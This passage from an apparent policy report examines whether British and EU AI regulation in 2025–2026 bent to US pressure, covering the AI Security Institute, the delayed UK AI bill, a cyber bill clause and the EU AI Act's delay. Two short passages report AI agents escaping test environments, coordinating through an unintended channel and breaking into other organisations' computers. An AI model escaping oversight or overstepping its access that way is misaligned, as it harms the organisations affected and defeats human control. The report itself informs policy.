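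### Could the British reasons have been sincere?

Both complaints fit the text. The signatories set up no new governance body and agreed no deadline for one, and the words "national security" do not appear. The version circulated to EU governments on 7 February has a footnote restricting the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so Britain had little reason to expect clauses on weapons. But a criminal who uses a commercial chatbot to plan a cyberattack is misusing a civil system. The declaration does not address such misuse, which Britain's safety institute (renamed the AI Security Institute that same week) existed partly to test for.

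Critics outside government shared Britain's view that the text was weak. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the leaked draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. None of them was trying to please Trump, so Britain, which had started the summit series to address AI safety, could have refused to sign for the same reasons.

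But a weak text is usually easy to sign. Dozens of governments signed this one, though some presumably also found it thin. Britain could have signed and published a note of its reservations. Instead it snubbed France, a close partner. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement.

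Ministers did little to explain the refusal. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, told Parliament in March that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security but had not reached agreement on every part, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records that in April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which words the government had wanted removed. Lord Vallance, answering for the government, named none and offered to write to her with the details. In July another minister, Twycross (2025), wrote to a different peer and repeated the two reasons given in February almost word for word. Clark's answer suggests a real negotiation, but only Britain's proposed amendments would show whether its diplomats had asked for stronger language on security or for less about the UN.

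### Was Britain protecting its relations with Washington?

Many observers thought at the time that Britain was following the United States, and they had some evidence. A Labour MP told The Guardian, "I think we have little strategic room but to be downstream of US." The MP feared that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would stop giving Britain's AI safety institute access to their newest models if Britain seemed too keen on regulation. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Trump had also just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the institute, had told Transformer that if the Americans did not sign, Britain "should strongly consider also declining".

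Downing Street damaged its case that Britain had decided independently. When reporters asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson said that they "were not aware of the US reasons or position". The American objections were already in the press. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that Kyle, asked about them the day before, had called the United States an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely". It is very hard to believe that British negotiators in Paris did not know the American position. Still, the implausible denial is weak evidence that Britain was following the United States, since a government with independent reasons would also want to avoid looking like a follower.

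The list of signatories is the best evidence against the theory that Britain refused to sign for fear of Washington. Canada and Mexico signed, although Trump had threatened both with 25% tariffs that month. Japan and South Korea, which depend on American troops for their defence, signed too. Accounts from the time report no American request that Britain refuse. Britain did have a plausible reason to be more cautious than the others, because it had a large public institute whose work depended on voluntary access to American companies' unreleased models, which most of them lacked. However, the evidence that this influenced the decision is one anonymous MP's opinion, and the companies had not publicly threatened to withdraw access.

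Academics at the University of Oxford, in *Expert Comment*, attributed Britain's refusal both to a wish to align with the United States and to an existing preference for lighter regulation. This fits the evidence better than either motive alone. Rachovitsa's broader case for alignment relies mostly on timing and on similar changes of vocabulary in the two countries. The same article also reports that Britain helped lead two joint testing exercises of the international network of safety institutes in which the United States took no part, which suggests that Britain was not simply following Washington.

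### The four questions

Britain signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul but not the one in Paris on 11 February. Nothing else changed that day, because no British law, budget or testing programme depended on the signature.

The refusal put Britain beside the United States and apart from its other closest allies, so diplomatically it was a move towards the American position at the time. It is doubtful that Britain also moved towards that position on policy. British ministers said they wanted more substance on security and global governance, and the United States strongly opposed global governance.

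The United States probably contributed to Britain's refusal, though it is unproven that it caused it. If Trump's officials had signed, Britain would have had to be the only G7 country to reject a text it mostly agreed with, and it is difficult to imagine a British government doing that over a lack of "practical clarity". The American refusal made it much easier for Britain to refuse too. This is a kind of influence that requires no threat, but it is far from showing that Britain adopted American policy.

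The refusal also did not commit Britain to anything. Ministers remained free to join later declarations and to regulate AI companies, and in the July 2025 letter Twycross still wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation".

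## British AI law and the technology deal with Washington

Between February 2025 and December 2026, British ministers had to make decisions about changing the job of a public body, dropping a promised law and giving up a tax. Such steps are bigger commitments than refusing to sign a summit declaration, since a government can still sign the next one. If Britain was following Washington, these decisions should be better evidence of it than the Paris refusal.

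### The AI Security Institute's new name

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

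These priorities suited the Trump administration. In Paris that week, Vance had complained about ideological bias and censorship, and Kyle now ruled both subjects out of the institute's work. That June, Lutnick renamed the American institute and gave it similar priorities.

But Lutnick acted almost four months after Kyle, so Britain cannot have copied the American change. At most, Kyle anticipated what Washington would like. He explained his decision by saying that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He did not mention the United States, but a minister hoping to please Trump would have been unlikely to tell Parliament that.

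Kyle also kept the subject of serious AI risks, which American negotiators had wanted left out of the Paris declaration, according to The Times. He warned Onwurah that such risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that Britain "cannot afford to ignore them". He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including the United States. Kyle changed the institute's research priorities but not its powers, and it still could not compel a company to hand over a model.

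### The AI bill that never appeared

Labour's promise to regulate the developers of the most powerful models began to weaken before Trump was elected. In July 2024 the new government set out its planned laws for the coming session of Parliament in its first King's Speech, but on AI it said only that it would look for suitable legislation. Ministers then planned a short bill that would have required companies to give the AI Safety Institute their models for testing.

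The Guardian reported on 24 February 2025 that ministers had hoped to publish this bill before Christmas but had delayed it until at least the summer to align with the Trump administration. It cited three Labour sources who knew the plans. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, and attributed the earlier one to both the wish to align with Trump and a fear that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

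The second delay came about because Kyle now wanted one large bill covering copyright as well as safety. Copyright was the most bitter dispute in British AI policy. In late 2024 the government had proposed letting developers train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the idea, and Parliament passed a law in 2025 requiring ministers to report on their progress towards a solution, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). When ministers reported in March 2026, they no longer favoured a broad exception for AI training, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Kyle had therefore tied a fairly narrow safety measure to a dispute that continued for another nine months without a full settlement.

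The plans also became less ambitious. In evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a witness repeated a rumour that the government had delayed even its consultation on the bill until the new year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected the bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. The 2026 King's Speech contained no AI bill. Ministers instead proposed a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would strengthen regulators' duty to encourage growth, a change the charity Glitch criticised in *AI: Regulating For Rights*.

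Public opinion does not explain the retreat. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie cites a December 2025 poll in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator. Ritchie is campaigning for such a regulator, but even if the poll overstated support by a wide margin, a majority would still be in favour.

Investment is a stronger explanation. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how the government of Keir Starmer, prime minister until July 2026, hoped that AI would produce economic growth and relied largely on American money to pay for it. Starmer published his plan for this a week before Trump took office, so he did not need Trump to persuade him. The wish for investment is still difficult to separate from the wish to please Washington, because American companies and the American president were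 likely to dislike the same bill. The two motives would have led to different decisions only if the companies had accepted a law that the White House opposed, and ministers never published a draft that could have tested this.

Ministers probably did delay the bill in early 2025 partly out of deference to Trump. The Guardian's sources were anonymous, but they belonged to the governing party and had little to gain from saying so. However, they described what ministers wanted, and no account has emerged of an American official asking Britain to drop the bill. Trump's influence explains less of the later delay. By summer 2026 the White House had arranged its own early access to frontier models and Britain had a new prime minister, but the bill still had not returned.

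### The Technology Prosperity Deal

On 18 September 2025, Britain agreed to closer alignment with the United States when Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit. Kirkwood describes the deal as an informal memorandum of understanding. The two governments planned to work together on nuclear energy, quantum technologies and AI research, promote exports of data centres and AI models, align policy, and jointly develop AI standards.

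The two governments gave the work on standards to AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which were to develop best practice for measuring what advanced models can do. This was closer to coordination than to alignment, since AISI was the larger body and did not have to adopt American methods. The work also depended on CAISI, which lost much of its influence in 2026. On policy, the governments said they would advance "pro-innovation" frameworks for AI. A Conservative government had already used this term, which resembles Vance's language, to describe Britain's approach in a 2023 white paper, so Starmer could sign the deal without changing any British rules.

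Like the Paris declaration, the memorandum was not legally binding. The two governments tied the start of their cooperation to progress on a wider trade agreement from May 2025, which allowed Washington to stop joint work on AI over a dispute about food or tax.

By mid-December it had done so. The disputes were over British restrictions on American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted, but that the two sides still disagreed on the digital services tax and online safety. In late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial.

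Much of the publicity in September 2025 was about the £31 billion of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure, that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and other companies announced alongside the deal. Neither government had promised the money, so neither could make a company spend it, and OpenAI pulled out in April 2026. Companies could also still build British data centres while the memorandum was suspended. Ministers therefore had less reason than the joint announcement suggested to treat the investment as a reward for agreeing with Trump.

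The suspension is evidence against the view that light regulation of AI secures good relations with Washington. When the Trump administration suspended the deal in December 2025, Britain had no AI law, had postponed its only plan for one and had signed a statement about aligning policy. The disputes behind the suspension had little to do with frontier AI.

### The digital services tax and online safety

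The digital services tax is a 2% charge on the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from these services, including more than £25 million from British users. A company that earns £1 billion a year from British users owes about £20 million. Britain introduced the tax in 2020 because multinational companies could make money from British users while paying most of their tax elsewhere.

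US administrations object to the tax because most of the companies large enough to pay it are American. Trump threatened tariffs over it in his first term. In February 2025 he warned in a memorandum that the United States would investigate taxes and regulations that discriminated against its companies and respond with tariffs. His administration has since threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. The threat is powerful because the tariff would fall on British exporters of all kinds, who have nothing to do with the tax.

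Starmer nearly cut the tax in return for lower tariffs but kept it. In August 2026 the government of his successor, Andy Burnham, said it was willing to discuss the tax. Politico reported that this meant replacing the tax with "a global solution" once one existed, according to Kirkwood. That had also been the British position when the tax began, so Burnham had not clearly conceded anything. Campaigners still feared he would give up the tax for a trade deal.

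Kirkwood thinks online safety rules may be even more contentious. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to deal with illegal content and protect children, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine those that do not. The Trump administration regards such European rules as censorship of Americans. The Act mainly covers platforms and search engines, so weakening it would barely change how Britain treats frontier models. But it would show Washington that withholding cooperation on AI could change British technology law, and Britain would then find it harder to pass an AI law that the White House disliked.

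### Burnham's first months

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026. He had suggested that he would enforce regulation more strongly and abandon the "tech boosterism" of the Starmer years, but Kirkwood calls his approach in office "scattered". He also inherited Britain's dependence on foreign models. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, warned in his first week that a few American and Chinese companies dominated advanced AI and that nobody knew on what terms Britain could use it. They recommended building up British strengths, including AISI, so that Britain had something to offer in return for access.

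That summer, AI agents repeatedly escaped their developers' control. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 7 September about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. One agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through an unintended channel. Narayan believed that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He pointed to £115 million for AI biosecurity and responding to agent incidents, and to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, but did not announce an AI bill.

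Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, concluded that Britain needed an AI bill to protect human rights. The government made no commitments by the deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

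Burnham chose to start with an international agreement. He told the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 and then develop a "new global code", which the government is pursuing through its proposed Manchester Compact. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said at the same conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". These statements put international principles ahead of a British AI bill, since only the code had a forum and a year.

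Narayan's argument against a bill was weak. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, because it lacked the data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed works risks a civil claim from their owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's government had also proposed in 2024 to loosen the copyright rules he now presented as a safeguard. Most importantly, those rules do nothing about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

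A better argument for putting principles first is that Britain has no leading AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. If American companies disliked a British law, they could withhold products or stop giving AISI early access. A common code would spread that risk over many countries. Ritchie argues the reverse, that a country with its own rules has more to trade in a negotiation and better evidence of what works. Ritchie also proposes separating AISI from any regulator and strictly limiting what the two could share, so that companies could still speak freely to the institute.

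Starting with a global code departs from the American approach, because the Trump administration opposes global rules for AI. But until Britain secures such a code, American developers have no more legal duties under a British AI law than they would if Burnham agreed with Trump.

### The clause on AI companies

In October 2026 Burnham's government moved towards binding rules on AI through a cybersecurity law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the cybersecurity duties of essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. All of these organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against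 AI-enabled cyberattacks and "loss of control", in which an AI system escapes human oversight. He wanted operators to report near misses as well as harm. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Ministers tabled an amendment on AI a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them happening again. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation (regulations they make under an Act) after consulting the industry.

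Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly. On this reading, if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and penalise it for refusing. The article is a critic's opinion piece, and ministers describe a narrower aim. The two accounts are compatible because Acts of Parliament often grant wide powers that governments use sparingly. Nobody can know how far the amendment will reach until ministers write the regulations.

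Enforcement abroad would be difficult because a developer in California with no British office could ignore an inspector. The government would need to put pressure on the developer's British customers. Another set of amendments to the same bill, published in August, might let ministers do this. According to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, ministers could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to remove its products, on national security grounds. The government adapted this power from the one Britain used against the Chinese company Huawei, a policy that Washington had strongly encouraged, but Martin does not describe the new power as limited to Chinese suppliers.

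Smith objects that regulation already limits Britain's access to AI, citing a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. This is a real problem for a country that needs the newest models to defend its networks. But Britain had no AI statute at the time, so other laws or commercial choices must explain the delayed and withheld releases, and they are poor evidence of what the new clause would do.

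The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill becomes an Act.

Even if the clause passes, Britain will be a long way from the law that Labour promised. A month after ministers tabled the amendment, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory right to examine models, a general duty to report incidents and a power to halt a release. It recommended new domestic laws alongside an international convention, and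 did not suggest delaying the laws.

### Did British law follow American policy?

| British decision | What changed | Towards the US position of that date? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's new name, February 2025 | Research priorities | Yes on bias and free speech, no on loss of control | No |
| Delay of the AI bill, from early 2025 | Ministers put off a promised law | Yes | No, a later government can still legislate |
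| Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | A statement of shared aims, soon suspended | Yes, mostly in words | No |
| Digital services tax, to December 2026 | Nothing, beyond an offer to talk | No | The existing tax does |
| Cyber bill clause, October 2026 | A proposed power over AI suppliers | Partly | It will if it passes, once ministers make regulations |

Because of its timing, the clause both matches and conflicts with American policy. On 9 October, ten days before ministers tabled it, the White House demanded that AI companies disclose incidents involving their models, so both governments wanted to know more about AI failures. But Washington had opposed foreign regulation of American technology companies since early 2025, and the clause could make those companies accountable to British officials.

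The evidence that the United States caused these decisions is strongest for the delay of the AI bill, but even there it concerns what ministers thought Washington wanted. The clause looks more like an independent response to the same events, since Narayan had promised in early September to apply the lessons of the summer's incidents to Britain's cybersecurity rules. Only the tax dispute looks like coercion, because Washington made a specific demand and threatened a penalty against a country that exports a great deal to the United States. Britain had still not given way by December 2026.

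## The European Union's delay of its AI Act

Unlike Britain, which had no AI law to weaken, the European Union had the most extensive one in the world. In June 2026 it postponed the law's rules for high-risk AI systems by a year or more, weeks before most of them were due to apply. By then the Trump administration had been threatening tariffs over European technology laws for more than a year. The AI Act is therefore the allied AI law that American pressure is most likely to have changed.

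### The duties in the AI Act

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk based on what it is used for. One list covers sensitive decisions, such as who gets a job, a university place, a loan or asylum. Another covers products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must assess its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to check whether it marks women down, and a recruiter would have to be able to overrule its rankings.

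The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever people use it for. According to the European Commission, a developer must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

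The general-purpose rules matter more to Washington than the high-risk rules do, because most developers of systemic-risk models are American or Chinese. The high-risk rules affect European banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers at least as much as American software companies.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission wanted the length of the delay to depend on when technical standards were ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green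 light to simplification of EU rules*. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for sensitive decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
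| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay will last longer than 16 months for some products, because a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches its ranking software in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. Each month of delay therefore means more systems may never have to meet the high-risk rules.

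The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also weakened several duties. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to "support the development" of that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. A developer that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in a public database, but with less information. AI in a product no longer counts as a safety component if it only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

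The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add similar AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. For medical devices, toys and some other products, the Commission can lift AI Act duties that duplicate equally strict product rules.

But the Omnibus also added to the Act. The ban on sexual deepfakes followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The ban covers systems designed to undress people in pictures, and general image generators that predictably produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act, became the main supervisor of applications built by the developer of the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. It can inspect companies' premises and impose fines. ChatGPT and Gemini will therefore be supervised mostly by one regulator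 rather than by 27 national ones.

Legislators wrote that they wanted to ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection". It is hard to accept that protection is not reduced during the delay, when a rejected job applicant lacks protections that the 2024 Act had promised from August 2026. The claim is more plausible for machinery, provided the Commission writes the replacement rules on time.

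### American pressure

Most of the Trump administration's complaints were about two other laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Vance attacked the first in Paris. The second restricts how the largest platforms can use their market power, for example to favour their own services.

American officials did object to one part of the AI Act. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code that July anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused.

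The EU was negotiating over American tariffs at the same time. By early July a leaked memo from the talks suggested that Brussels might soften its enforcement of technology law in exchange for lower tariffs, according to *Digital sovereignty can’t be bargained away* (2025), a note by Supramundane Agency, a consultancy that opposed the idea. Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, reached a deal on 27 July in Turnberry, Scotland. In a joint statement on 21 August, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement named EU laws on deforestation and corporate sustainability that troubled American companies, but not the AI Act.

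The most open threats came after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. On 24 November 2025 Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that the United States could lower its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU relaxed its digital rules. In December the White House published a National Security Strategy that criticised Europe's "failed focus on regulatory suffocation", as GMF notes. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship. One of them was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the Digital Services Act.

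The threats continued after the Omnibus passed. In July 2026 the EU fined Google, and the US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress urged Trump that week to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301, a trade law that allows retaliatory tariffs. In October the administration repeated that it would not lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) quoted.

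All this is coercion, but Washington was not demanding the delay that the EU adopted. A government under pressure might offer an easy concession instead of the one demanded, and the delay was easy to offer because many Europeans favoured it. If the Commission meant the delay as a concession, however, it got little in return, since Washington repeated the steel threat less than three months after the Omnibus took effect.

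### European reasons for the delay

European leaders had called for lighter regulation before Trump took office. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence: Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (2026) traces the Omnibus to October 2024, when the heads of government asked for action on two reports about Europe's weak economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. On 8 November 2024, three days after Trump's election, the leaders called in Budapest for "a simplification revolution". From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages of changes to existing laws, on subjects including farming, chemicals, defence and cars. The AI changes were part of the seventh package.

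The late technical standards gave the EU a specific reason to delay the high-risk rules. The AI Act says, for instance, that a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but leaves much of the detail to standards that European bodies write. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to guess what a regulator will accept, and may pay for the wrong tests. By 2026 these standards were late, and so were some of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Legislators gave both delays as reasons for the new dates, and nobody has suggested that the US government delayed the standards.

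The EU also weakened duties that did not depend on the late standards, such as the one on staff training. Legislators cited the cost to small companies, and many European businesses had complained about this cost. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had made a similar request in June. American technology companies also lobbied for a delay, but the machinery exemption mainly helps manufacturing, an industry in which Europe is strong.

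The Commission at first refused to delay the Act. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 4 July that there would be no pause and no grace period, but the Commission proposed a delay four and a half months later.

### The order of events

| Date | In Europe | From Washington |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2024 | Draghi's report; leaders call for simpler rules | Trump wins the election |
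| February 2025 | The Commission begins its simplification packages | Vance attacks European rules; Trump threatens tariffs over digital regulation |
| April 2025 | | The US mission opposes the draft code of practice |
| July 2025 | Companies ask for a pause; the Commission refuses and publishes the code | Turnberry trade deal |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Joint statement on trade |
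| September 2025 | Draghi calls for a pause of the high-risk rules | |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the delay on the 19th | Lutnick links steel tariffs to digital rules on the 24th |
| December 2025 | | National Security Strategy; visa bans |
| June 2026 | The Parliament and the member states approve the delay | |
| July and August 2026 | Google fine; enforcement begins for general-purpose models | Threats over the fine |
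| October 2026 | | Renewed threat over steel |

This sequence rules out the simplest version of the claim that American pressure caused the delay. The campaign for simpler rules began before Trump returned to office, and Lutnick's offer on steel came too late to have caused the proposal.

Between July and November 2025, the Commission changed its mind about a pause, and that change is harder to explain. The trade deal and Draghi's call both came in those months, and the standards were still unfinished as the August 2026 deadline approached. The dates alone cannot separate these possible causes. Only the Commission's internal papers or the records of the trade talks could show whether American tariffs influenced the decision.

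The timing of the Parliament's votes is weak evidence of a link between the delay and the trade deal. *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (Stan, 2026), published on the day of the Omnibus vote, reports that the Parliament also approved the trade deal in June 2026, by 440 votes to 151. The delay had to pass by then anyway, because the old deadline was less than seven weeks away.

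### The rules that the EU kept

The Omnibus did not postpone any of the duties for general-purpose models. It changed one detail, removing the Commission's power to give the code of practice general legal force. Developers can still use the code to show they comply, and those that do not sign it must show compliance another way.

Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

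Three weeks later, on 24 August, the office used its new powers to send formal questions to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties. Borak (2026) reported two days later that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September and said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests come before any decision to open a formal investigation.

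The Commission became more forceful as it learned more about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for the developers "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received information requests. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

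Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents escaped during testing, while many of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market.

The AI Office may also be too small for the work. It had 140 staff in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office had also struggled to get information from developers before it had the power to demand it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official said in March 2026 that the larger developers were hesitant to share information. The EU has shown that it will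 question American developers, but it has not yet shown that it will fine one under the AI Act or take its model off the market while Washington is threatening tariffs.

### The planned technology dialogue

In her State of the Union speech of September 2025, von der Leyen rejected American interference, saying "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations." The Commission has nevertheless looked for a way to discuss enforcement with Washington. In June 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Virkkunen would be responsible for bringing the United States into a dialogue about the EU's digital cases against American companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen*, 2026). Euronews' *Η ΕΕ ζητά διάλογο με τις ΗΠΑ καθώς οξύνονται οι εντάσεις* (2026) reports that the EU asked for dialogue again on 24 July, after the Google fine.

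Such a dialogue could be harmless if European officials only explain decisions they have already made. Letting American officials bargain over a case before it is decided would be a real concession, particularly once the AI Office has cases against American developers. Despite the plan, the EU fined Google a month after Handelsblatt's report.

Virkkunen has argued that the two sides are closer than they seem, saying in September 2026 that American courts and state laws were producing similar protections (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She has an obvious interest in playing down a conflict that could cost European exporters money. But California's safety law and the White House's October demand for incident reports support her argument, since the EU already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

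Trust between the EU and the US fell even as some of their policies became more similar. In *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) attributes much of the decline to Trump's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, which hardened European officials' attitudes. They had another reason for suspicion in June, when American export controls cut off Europe's access to Anthropic's newest models. But European governments still want American chips, and the EU joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain pact, that same month, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

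### Retreat or simplification?

Critics see the Omnibus as a retreat. Civil society groups told GMF's delegation that the Commission had gone from championing technology laws to undermining them. The Commission publicly refused to delay the Act, then dropped that refusal within months, in the same period as a trade deal on very unequal terms. Officials who feared tariffs would also have had good reason to present a concession as their own idea.

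The content of the Omnibus fits the other explanation better. It postponed rules that European companies had complained about, helped small firms and machine makers, and gave the AI Office more power over the largest American developers. A Commission that wanted to please Washington would have weakened the code of practice, postponed the enforcement that began in August 2026 or been lenient with Google.

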